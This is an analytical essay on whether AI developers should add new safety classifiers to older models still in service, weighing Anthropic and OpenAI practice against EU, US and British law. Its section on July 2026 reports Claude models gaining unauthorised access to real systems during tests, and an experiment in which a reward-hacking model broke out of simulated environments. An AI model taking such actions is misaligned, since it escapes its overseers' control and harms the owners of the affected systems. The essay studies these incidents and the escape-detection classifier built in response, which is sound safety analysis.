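This condition is easier to meet than it sounds. Anthropic describes making such a weapon as a long process that requires skill, often fails and has one or more bottlenecks. As an invented example, suppose the process takes ten steps and an attacker using Sonnet 4.5 has a 90% chance of completing each one. The chance of completing all ten is then 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. If the chance per step with Sonnet 4 were 60%, the overall chance would be 0.6%, less than a twentieth of the chance with Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic's advice would be harmless. If it were 70% per step, the overall chance would be 2.8%, about a twelfth of the chance with Sonnet 4.5, and the attacker would do better with the older model.

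The case for not adding new safeguards to Sonnet 4 therefore depends on how much less capable it was, and a modest difference in skill can change the conclusion. In February 2026, Anthropic called Sonnet 4's abilities in biology and chemistry "noticeably weaker" than those of Opus 4.6, which is consistent with both of these hypothetical figures.

Anthropic has since made the practice more selective. *Refusals and fallback*, part of its current documentation, explains that Anthropic sets safeguards for each model and each kind of danger according to the model's capability. If a classifier blocks a request, customers can have the system retry it on a model that Anthropic recommends for that kind of danger. If Anthropic recommends none, the refusal stands. Customers can also name their own fallback models, but only from Anthropic's permitted list. In the Claude app, Opus 5 users can turn off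 the automatic switch and send a flagged message to a less capable model themselves.

This is better than the 2025 advice, because the developer can choose where to send blocked requests based on the danger involved. But it still makes older models part of the safety system. A developer that judges an old version harmless enough to receive blocked requests should test that judgement against those requests, which are more suspicious than ordinary traffic.

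### Which Claude models have classifiers now

Anthropic lists six models with classifiers that can decline a request in this way: Fable 5, Fable 5.1, Opus 5, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Haiku is the smallest line, so this kind of protection is no longer limited to the largest models. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, which serve as fallbacks, are not on the list, but they may have other classifiers, as Sonnet 4.5 did before the list existed.

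Besides weapons, the classifiers cover cyberattacks, other harms, attempts to extract the model's private reasoning, and help with building competing AI models, which Anthropic restricts in its commercial terms. A developer deciding whether to extend classifiers like these to an older model should count only the ones that reduce risk to people as safety benefits.

It is harder to tell whether older models have received new cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* describes safeguards that automatically block requests for help with ransomware, mass data theft and similar activities. They also block some riskier kinds of legitimate security work, but professionals can apply for an exemption for that work. Anthropic defines the coverage by model line, not by version. Read literally, this includes older Opus and Sonnet versions still in service,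 but it would be unwise to assume so because Anthropic uses the same names for models released a year apart.

As of September 2026, Anthropic measures few false alarms from its biology classifier, so it can charge customers for refused biology requests to discourage repeated attempts to get round the classifier. When the filters first reached Sonnet 4.5, they were still being refined, and a developer might reasonably have hesitated to impose them on customers of an older model. The low number of false alarms largely removes that reason not to retrofit the biology classifier.

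### What OpenAI introduced with GPT-5

OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a guide for API customers, describes classifiers "for GPT-5 and forward". OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk. A customer whose requests repeatedly reach a high level gets errors and a warning email. If such requests continue, usually for more than seven days, OpenAI ends the customer's access to GPT-5. It can also block an individual user of a customer's product if the customer sends an anonymous identifier for each user. OpenAI says it may currently apply these blocks to suspicious activity in biology and chemistry.

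OpenAI can block a whole account, but its main penalty removes access only to GPT-5. A customer that lost only GPT-5 could presumably send the same requests to o3 or GPT-4o, which stayed in the API. The guide is inconsistent about individual users. OpenAI first describes the block as covering access to its models in general, then as an error on future GPT-5 requests. Extending a user's ban to older models would take almost no work and would close off the easiest way around the new classifiers.

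OpenAI gives no reason in the guide for starting with GPT-5. The obvious explanation is GPT-5's capability in biology, which would be the same kind of reason Anthropic gave for Sonnet 4. But it would be a weaker justification for excluding OpenAI's last models before GPT-5. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that, before adding safeguards, OpenAI had found that models like deep research, its earlier research assistant, were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. A model that close to the threshold is a much better candidate for a retrofit than one that never approached it.

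Older models had some monitoring too. OpenAI says it runs safety checks on its models, including every version customers have fine-tuned. The guide limits only this system of classifiers and penalties to GPT-5 and later models.

For GPT-5, OpenAI also replaced its earlier safety training with a method it calls safe completions. Earlier production models were trained either to comply fully or to refuse, depending on how harmful the request looked. OpenAI found that this worked badly for questions with both innocent and dangerous uses, such as a technical question about setting off fireworks. Such a model might fully answer a malicious user or refuse an innocent one.

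This safeguard is part of the model's weights, so OpenAI could have added it to GPT-4o only by training the model further. That is a far better reason to defer it than developers have for deferring a classifier. Routing ChatGPT's most sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to GPT-5 was a partial substitute.

OpenAI applies other controls at the product level. *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* describes automated checks that can delay or withhold an answer in ChatGPT, in OpenAI's coding tool Codex and in the API. In an earlier edition of the page, OpenAI named only Codex and the API, and said that the new checks applied to only some of the GPT-5.6 models and that ChatGPT would get them when GPT-5.6 arrived there. The checks therefore spread across products along with a new model, and the later edition's broader wording doesn't establish that they run on every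 older model those products still offer.

The earlier page also suggested that users who didn't want to wait could retry with a faster model, which might be less capable. Like Anthropic's advice about Sonnet 4, this advice is sensible for someone with a harmless question, but it is safe only if the faster model can't do the dangerous task.

### After the incidents of July 2026

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards so that testers could measure their full abilities, and an outside company's misconfigured test environment had left them connected to the internet. Days later the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during the institute's tests.

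A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) listed the changes the company had made. Anthropic had built a classifier that detects a model trying to break out of a test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. It had added a modified version of the classifier to the riskier parts of training and expanded its after-the-fact review of AI agents' actions to cover most other internal use. Outside organisations that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards must now isolate the models properly and monitor them as they run.

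Nearly all of these measures protect Anthropic's own operations and those of its testers. Anthropic names no older public model that received a new safeguard. This is partly reasonable, because the incidents involved models whose safeguards Anthropic had deliberately reduced, while its generally released models already had classifiers against cyberattacks.

Mythos 5 fits that explanation less well. Starting with the testers was defensible, since they run such exercises many thousands of times under conditions that encourage a model to keep trying. But Mythos 5 had been involved in one of the incidents, and selected partners were using it without cyber safeguards while Anthropic was still developing rules for them at the end of August.

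Anthropic did go back and test some released models. It had deliberately trained one model in flawed environments that rewarded cheating, to see whether this would produce behaviour like that in the incidents. In simulations based partly on those incidents, the model broke out of its simulated test environment and attacked simulated outside systems. Anthropic then ran several of its public models through the same simulations, and none behaved as badly. ONR expects this kind of review when an operator learns something new about a risk. Anthropic also added tests for the behaviour to its checks on future models, including a hacking exercise with no legitimate solution.

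The same post reports that from April 2026, before the incidents, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, transferred some researchers from training to safeguards and security, and paused most new product features. Most teams had finished by early summer. This weakens the argument from scarce staff, because a large developer can evidently take people from other work for an urgent safety project without taking them from safety work on the next model.

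### What the safety policies promise

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all base their safeguards mainly on a model's capabilities. In the policies that METR compared in December 2025, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. At the next level, "Critical", it requires safeguards even during development. Google DeepMind uses Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm.

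Both companies measure danger against a fixed baseline. OpenAI asks how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares the expected harm with a world without generative AI. Under these definitions, an old model doesn't become less dangerous when a competitor releases an equally capable open model. If either company used the open model as a reason not to protect the old one, it would depart from its own method of classifying risk.

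METR counts nine companies, including these three, whose policies specify when to evaluate models, typically before deployment, during training and after deployment. It also lists the three among the companies that would halt deployment plans if dangerous capabilities appeared before the right mitigations were ready. That rule is written for planned releases, but its purpose would seem to apply equally to a model already in service that is later found to have a dangerous capability.

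Anthropic has the clearest arrangement for reviewing models already in service. It expects to publish a risk report every three to six months, covering all its models, including those it uses only internally. Because this schedule doesn't depend on new releases, Sonnet 4 came up for review again nine months after launch.

In these reports Anthropic estimates both the risk its models add to what other developers' models already pose and the risk there would be if every developer had similar models and practices. The second estimate addresses the problem that five companies could each excuse themselves by pointing to the other four. For Sonnet 4, it would cover the risk if every developer left a comparable model with only basic protections.

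The February report rated the risk of someone using Claude to make a known type of chemical or biological weapon as "very low but not negligible", and judged that Anthropic's activities as a whole passed a cost-benefit test for society. A company can pass that test and still leave out a cheap safeguard. The narrower ALARP question is whether the cost of putting the existing classifiers on Sonnet 4 would have been grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

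Under a capability threshold, a model's status also stays the same when safeguards become cheaper. Anthropic's classifier designs became far cheaper to run within a year. In the earlier invented example, with a bill of £1 million a month, a one-off installation cost of £50,000 and a catastrophe probability of 1 in 10,000 a year, the disproportion ceiling is about £133,000 for each month of protection. The 2025 design would cost £237,000 a month to run, so the developer could decline it however long the model had left. The later design would cost £10,000 a month, and the ceiling would cover its running and installation costs after about 12 days.

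Anthropic promises more for models above the threshold. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, commits it to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections, with classifiers "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers". This keeps released models from losing their existing protections. But the minimum is fixed at the 2025 standard, whereas HSE expects an operator to compare an old plant with current good practice. If a much stronger classifier appeared, Anthropic could keep its promise by running the original one on its older models.

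Anthropic also has a procedure for safeguards that fail after release. When someone finds a jailbreak, the company ranks it by severity and aims to strengthen the classifiers within days to weeks. One method is to have a language model generate many variations of the attack and train a classifier on them. This works better against attacks that resemble the original than against new kinds. The new classifier for Fable 5 shows that Anthropic can make such a repair to a model customers already use. The classifiers are therefore designed to be added to existing models, and the main decision is which models they should cover.

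Google's published practices are harder to match to individual model versions. Google now runs probes in its products. If it added them to Gemini models that were already in service, that would be a retrofit.

### The published record

In explaining the safeguards below, no developer has said that protecting an older model would cost too much. Anthropic left Sonnet 4 out because it judged the model less dangerous. OpenAI gives no reason in its guide for starting its API classifiers with GPT-5. To rely on the British allowance for old plant, a developer would have to publish estimates of what the retrofit would cost and how much risk it would remove.

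| Safeguard | First model | Older or released models covered | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-3 classifiers (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Sonnet 3.7 in a bug bounty only; Sonnet 4 left out | Sonnet 4 was well below the danger threshold |
| Cyber classifiers (Anthropic) | Not stated | Opus and Sonnet lines, versions not stated | None given for the choice of versions |
| Classifier against the Fable 5 jailbreak (Anthropic) | Claude Fable 5, July 2026 | Fable 5 itself, three weeks after release | Response to the jailbreak behind the government's order |
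| Classifier against escape from test environments (Anthropic) | Unreleased models, August 2026 | No older public model named | The incidents happened in tests with safeguards reduced |
| Biology and chemistry classifiers in the API (OpenAI) | GPT-5, August 2025 | None named | None given |
| Safe completions (OpenAI) | GPT-5, August 2025 | None directly; some GPT-4o conversations through routing | Refusal training handled dual-use questions badly |
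| Routing of conversations that show distress (OpenAI) | GPT-5 models as the destination, September 2025 | GPT-4o and other models in ChatGPT | Reasoning models followed safety rules more consistently |
| Extra biology and cyber checks (OpenAI) | Not stated; some GPT-5.6 models covered | ChatGPT, Codex and the API, versions not stated | None given for the choice of versions |

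## What the law requires for models already on the market

A developer that leaves an old model without a new safeguard rarely has to justify that decision. Under most laws written for AI, a developer's obligations for a model depend on when it first put the model on the market and whether it has changed the model since. Some of these laws let the developer leave an old model as it is, while others set a date by which it must comply. The rule that applies most directly to a missing safeguard comes from European product liability law, which covers products generally, including software.

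### Two more years for older models in the EU

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose AI models, including frontier models. These models can do many kinds of task, and other companies build them into their products. Since 2 August 2025, providers of new general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law.

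The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. The provider of such a model must also test it, assess and reduce the risk, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The duty to reduce risk matters most for deferral, because a provider might need a new safeguard to meet it.

Under *Article 111* of the Act, providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider places a model on the market when it first makes it available in the EU by any route, including an API, so hosted models get the extra time as well as downloadable ones. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* explains that from 2 August 2026 the Commission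 can fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The two-year transition period is longer than most hosted models last. A Claude Sonnet version launched the day before the cut-off, with the usual service life of about 13 months, would be retired about eleven months before the deadline. OpenAI's o3 and its August 2024 version of GPT-4o also have retirement dates well before August 2027. The transition in effect lets providers of models like these defer the Act's duties until retirement. It may not do so for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google now serves with no end date, and the provider of an open-weight model has no retirement date to wait for.

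OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the cut-off. If GPT-5 counts as a new model, OpenAI had to comply with the law immediately for that model but had two more years to do so for o3, which it offered through the same API. The deadlines depend on when each model was released, regardless of how dangerous it is.

### When a new version is the same model

Whether GPT-5 is new depends on what counts as a model under the law. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply a provider's duties from the main pretraining run through all later development, including changes after launch. The Commission treats further training by the same provider as part of the life of one model, so a legal "model" can include several model versions.

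Giving an old version more refusal training would therefore not make it a new model, so the provider would keep the extra time. But a version released in 2026 might also get the extra time if the provider developed it from a pretrained model that was on the market before August 2025. Developers rarely disclose which of their versions share a pretraining run, so outsiders often can't tell which date applies.

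The lifecycle rule also means that a provider's duties continue after its model passes the tests at launch. In the dispute over safety cases, this puts EU law closer to the view of Feakins and colleagues, who want a safety case to last until the model is decommissioned.

Under the guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider itself only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, and its duties then cover only the modification. Simmons & Simmons' *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* describes two easy cases. Both the original and the modified model get the extra time if both were on the market before August 2025, and neither does if both came later. The case is harder when someone heavily modifies an old open-weight model today, because only the original was on the market before that date.

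The guidelines don't bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a provider that reads the Act differently takes a risk.

### Retraining and unlearning

The guidelines also make an allowance for older models, similar to the British one for old plant. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, explains that providers don't have to retrain a model already on the market, or make it unlearn anything, if doing so isn't feasible. If information about the model is missing, the provider must disclose the gap and justify it.

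The reference to missing information suggests that the Commission was thinking mainly of training data, which a provider may have collected years earlier without keeping full records. A provider without those records would struggle to meet the Act's duties on copyright and training summaries. The allowance also fits pretraining data filtering, the one safeguard that a developer can't add later.

The Commission's test gives much less support to a developer that wants to leave out a classifier, because adding one requires neither retraining nor unlearning. It is less clear whether a developer could leave out further safety training. Such training is a form of retraining, but a developer that regularly fine-tunes its models could hardly call it infeasible. The test is also looser than ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") in one respect, because there is no agreed ratio of cost to benefit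 for deciding what is "feasible".

### Monitoring under the Code of Practice

Providers can show that they meet the Act's requirements by following the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) or by other adequate means. Meta declined to sign it. The code's safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, and its duties continue after release. Signatories agree to monitor such models on the market, keep appropriate safeguards in place throughout their lifecycle, and restrict or withdraw a model if its risk becomes unacceptable.

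Each signatory also submits a report on each model to the EU's AI Office, explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. It must update the report if it has reason to believe that something has materially undermined that explanation. A new jailbreak or giving the model new tools could do this. The arrival of a better safeguard probably wouldn't, because the risk without it was already considered acceptable and hasn't changed. Under ALARP, by contrast, the developer might have to add the safeguard.

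For its most capable models, a signatory must update the report at least every six months. One of the exceptions lets a signatory skip the update if it will release a more capable model within a month. This is a narrow legal version of the argument from the next model. In the running example, the new model is two months away, so the exception wouldn't apply yet. Even when the exception applies, it only excuses the signatory from updating the report, and the signatory must still keep risk acceptable.

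Under the six-month rule, the regular updates can stop while customers are still using an old version, because it may no longer be among the provider's most capable models once a successor appears. Anthropic's voluntary risk reports, by contrast, cover all its models.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments to the AI Act, has been in force since 27 July 2026. The package deals mostly with AI systems, which are finished products such as chatbots or programs for screening job applicants. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that it doesn't postpone the duties on general-purpose models. The amended Act has several cut-off dates for older products.

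| Already on the market | Cut-off | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 Aug 2025 | Comply by 2 Aug 2027 |
| Systems that generate text, images, audio or video | 2 Aug 2026 | Mark their output by 2 Dec 2026 |
| High-risk systems for listed uses | 2 Dec 2027 | Comply only if the design changes significantly |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 Aug 2028 | Comply only if the design changes significantly |
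| High-risk systems meant for public authorities | As for other high-risk systems | Comply by 2 Aug 2030 in any case |

The marking rule requires providers to make the output of generative systems identifiable by software as artificial. Providers with systems already in use must add this within four months, which EU legislators evidently thought was long enough to change every such product without disrupting the market. According to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, nobody has to mark content that was in circulation before 2 August 2026, although the Commission recommends it where technically feasible.

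The rule for high-risk systems is the opposite. A provider doesn't have to upgrade a system that was on the market before the cut-off unless it significantly changes the design. This is more generous than British practice, because the provider doesn't have to show that upgrading would cost too much or that the remaining risk is tolerable, and the exemption has no end date for systems sold to private customers. If one unit was on the market before the cut-off, the provider can also keep selling units of the same type and model under the exemption, as long as the design stays the same.

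The exemption gives providers a reason to leave old systems unchanged. A safety improvement that counts as a significant design change would subject the provider to all the duties it had avoided, and the recital that explains the exemption makes no exception for changes that reduce risk. A provider could argue that putting a classifier in front of a system doesn't change its design, but that argument might fail. Most frontier models aren't high-risk systems by themselves. The rule affects them when a customer builds one into a high-risk system, such as a recruitment tool, and then resists every change to it.

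The amendments also ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban applies from 2 December 2026, and the exemption for old high-risk systems doesn't override it. Even a system not intended for this purpose is illegal to place on the market if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Those safeguards must reliably prevent the output and correct any misuse that the provider observes or learns of.

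Under the recital on this ban, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. Safeguards that were adequate in 2025 may therefore be inadequate in 2027. HSE similarly compares an old plant with current good practice. A duty to correct observed misuse makes little sense unless it continues after launch, though a provider might object that the ban covers only placing a system on the market or putting it into service, which it did years ago. How much correction is reasonable depends partly on how the provider released the system, so the operator of a hosted service would have to do more than the publisher of open weights.

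### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, so it likely excludes some older models. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. It doesn't have to publish a new report for an unchanged older model, however far that model has fallen behind its others. The law doesn't precisely define a substantial modification. Large developers must explain in a published safety framework how they decide whether a modification is substantial, so they have some control over when they must publish a new report.

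The law still applies in part to older models. A developer's framework must cover its frontier models, and the developer must follow it or face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Not updating an old model's safeguards could break the law if the developer promised in its framework to keep safeguards current on every model in service, but not if it promised only to assess new models before release. Either way, the developer must review the framework every year and report critical safety incidents involving models of any age, normally within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

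New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, closely follows California's approach but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws mainly require disclosure, and neither sets a general standard for when an old model needs a new safeguard.

### Fixing only the latest version

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) addresses deferral much more directly. It requires manufacturers of software and connected devices to fix security vulnerabilities throughout a product's support period, which is normally at least five years. Most of the Act's duties apply from 11 December 2027.

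Article 13(10) makes an exception for software that the manufacturer has since replaced with a substantially modified version. Under the operative text, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces as *CHAPTER II*, the manufacturer may limit vulnerability fixes to the latest version if users of earlier ones can move to it free of charge and without additional costs to adapt the hardware and software around it. The recital's example is a new desktop operating system that runs on users' existing computers. The manufacturer must still keep up its other security work, such as maintaining a policy for receiving reports of vulnerabilities.

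The law permits deferral if the user can easily leave the old version. Someone using a chatbot in an app usually can, because the developer switches the model and the app stays the same. A business that has pinned its software to a dated snapshot may have to rewrite prompts and repeat its tests. If that counts as adapting its software environment, the manufacturer couldn't rely on the exception for that customer. The move must also be free, a condition that is hard to apply to an API that charges by the token. Charging the same price for the new version might satisfy it, but charging more probably wouldn't.

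HSE leaves customers' costs out of the comparison, but under the EU's Article 13(10) they count against the manufacturer, which can't avoid a repair by passing the cost to users. In the earlier example, the £20 million that customers spent on testing a replacement could therefore oblige the manufacturer to keep repairing the old version.

The Act covers only some hosted AI, though. It covers remote processing if a product's manufacturer designed the processing or had it designed, and the product needs it to perform one of its functions. The European Union gives the example of a mobile app that depends on an API developed by the same manufacturer. A developer's own chatbot app and the model behind it would seem to qualify. A model that customers reach only through a website or a bare API is more like ordinary cloud software, which comes under a separate directive on network security. The Act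 doesn't cover open-weight models whose developers don't make money from them.

The duty is also limited to cybersecurity. A flaw that lets a malicious web page take over an AI assistant looks like a vulnerability in the usual sense, but a missing biological weapons classifier doesn't, because the person asking for help isn't attacking the product's security. A product already on the market in December 2027 is exempt from most of the duties unless the manufacturer substantially modifies it. A security update that lowers the risk and leaves the product's intended purpose unchanged isn't a substantial modification, so it doesn't end the exemption.

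### Liability for missing updates

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI systems, whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud. People can claim compensation from a manufacturer, without proving it was careless, if a defective product injures them, damages their property or destroys their data. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026.

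A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Under the 1985 directive, courts assessed defectiveness as of the time the manufacturer put the product into circulation. Under the new directive, courts also consider later events if the manufacturer keeps control of the product, which includes being able to supply updates. The developer of a hosted model can supply updates until it switches the model off.

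Under Article 11, a manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on the market. It loses this defence if the defect comes from a lack of software updates "necessary to maintain safety" and supplying them was within its control. If a developer had a finished classifier and put it only on its next model, a claimant could argue that the developer had lost this defence.

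Under Article 7, a product isn't defective solely because a better one, or an update, is already on the market or comes later. Suppose an old version encourages a vulnerable user to harm himself, and its successor has a classifier that would have stopped the conversation. To win, the user has to show that the old version was less safe than people were entitled to expect when it harmed him, and the successor's existence alone doesn't prove that. But the classifier is good evidence that the danger was known and that the developer could have prevented it. As such safeguards become common, people may also be entitled to expect more safety.

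The same reasoning could apply to misuse by others. The directive doesn't let a manufacturer reduce its liability because a third party's act contributed to the damage. The victim of a cyberattack that used an old model would still have to prove that the model was defective and that the defect helped cause the loss. That would probably be difficult if the attacker could have used another model, although courts can presume a defect or its causal role in some technically complex cases.

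The directive has no equivalent of gross disproportion, so a developer can't answer a claim by proving that the retrofit would have cost too much. Cost may still influence what safety people are entitled to expect. But the directive doesn't require anyone to supply updates. A developer may defer a safeguard and accept the risk of paying compensation, but no payment could make up for the harm of a catastrophe.

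The starting date leaves out most of today's models, and it may be hard to apply to hosted models. Unlike cars, hosted models are not placed on the market as separate units, so if a version launched in 2025 takes on a new customer in 2027, it isn't obvious whether the customer has received an old product or a new one. EU laws treat this kind of question differently. For high-risk systems under the AI Act, all units of a type take the date on which the first was placed on the market, while under the Cyber Resilience Act each product has to meet the security requirements when it goes on the market. Courts will probably have to decide which approach suits a service.

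### American tort law

American courts have been much more reluctant to make manufacturers improve products after selling them. The usual reference is the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), the American Law Institute's influential summary of the case law. Under section 10, a seller may have to warn customers about a danger it discovers after the sale. The duty depends on whether the risk is substantial and justifies the burden of giving a warning, and whether the seller can identify the people who need the warning, who must be unaware of the danger and able to act on it. Some states do not recognize even this duty to warn.

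Under section 11, a seller is liable for not recalling a product only if a government order made under a statute or regulation specifically required the recall, or if the seller began one voluntarily and carried it out carelessly. Courts have worried that a wider duty would punish companies for improving their designs, since each improvement would oblige them to rebuild everything they had sold before. In *Gregory v Cincinnati Inc.* (1995), the Michigan Supreme Court refused to impose a continuing duty to repair or recall on the maker of an industrial press. In *Patton v Hutchinson Wil-Rich* (1993), which concerned a farm cultivator, the Kansas Supreme Court accepted a duty to warn after the sale but rejected a duty to retrofit.

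These rules suit a downloaded model fairly well, because its developer has given up control of the copies. They suit a hosted model badly, because the developer has the model on its own servers and knows who its customers are, whereas the manufacturer of a press has to find it and send someone to work on it. In *Proximity-Driven Liability* (2014), written before language models were an issue, Bryant Walker Smith expected sellers' duties after sale to grow as sellers gained more information about their products, more access to them and more control over how people used them.

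An injured person might avoid the limits on recall by arguing that the developer provides an ongoing service rather than making a one-time sale. The question would then be whether the developer was careless to answer a request without the safeguard on the day it arrived. Courts haven't settled whether an AI service is a product. In *Garcia v Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida allowed product liability claims about a chatbot app to proceed, but that early ruling did not decide whether anyone was liable.

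If ordinary negligence applies, cost comes back into the calculation. In *United States v Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand proposed that a party is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. In the notation used for ALARP, leaving out a safeguard is negligent if

C < B.

Hand's test is the ALARP comparison with a disproportion factor of 1. In the earlier example, where a safeguard worth £8,000 had a ceiling of £80,000, a developer that refused to spend £50,000 would fail the British test but pass Hand's. A court would also consider the matter only after someone had been harmed, and it might blame a criminal misuser instead of the developer. Tort law therefore gives developers much less reason to retrofit a safeguard against a rare catastrophe than against frequent harms to individual users.

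### Whether ALARP binds AI developers

The British test could apply to AI companies. Section 3 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that their businesses don't expose people they don't employ to health or safety risks. The section isn't limited to factories or physical products, and an AI company with staff in Britain is an employer. Under section 40, an accused employer has to prove that doing more wasn't reasonably practicable.

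Courts have read the duty broadly. In *R v Board of Trustees of the Science Museum* (1993), a cooling tower had exposed passers-by to the possibility of legionnaires' disease. The Court of Appeal held that the prosecution didn't have to prove anyone had inhaled the bacteria, because a possibility of danger was enough. In *R v Chargot* (2008), the House of Lords added that the risk must be material, not trivial or fanciful. A prosecutor could try to apply these rulings to a hosted model that repeatedly encouraged vulnerable users to harm themselves.

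Such a prosecution would face serious obstacles. The Act applies mainly within Great Britain, but a frontier developer may train its model, run its servers and choose its safeguards in the United States. A court would have to decide whether answering a British user's question from abroad counts as conducting a business in Britain. It would also have to decide whether the duty extends to what a stranger later does with an answer, because the usual cases involve dangers that come directly from the employer's own work.

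Section 6 is a less likely route. It places duties on those who design, manufacture or supply articles for use at work, and the definition of an article refers to machinery, equipment, appliances and their components. A model inside a factory robot might qualify as a component, but a general chatbot would be hard to fit within that definition. If the section did apply, a supplier that had sold a model would have to give customers revised safety information, so far as is reasonably practicable, when it became known that something posed a serious risk. This duty is closer to the American duty to warn than to a duty to retrofit.

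No reported case appears to have applied either section to the developer of a general-purpose AI model. But an employer that uses such a model at work already has duties to its staff and to others affected by its business. If a developer doesn't add a new safeguard to an old model version, a hospital or chemical plant that relies on that version may have to add its own protection or stop using it.
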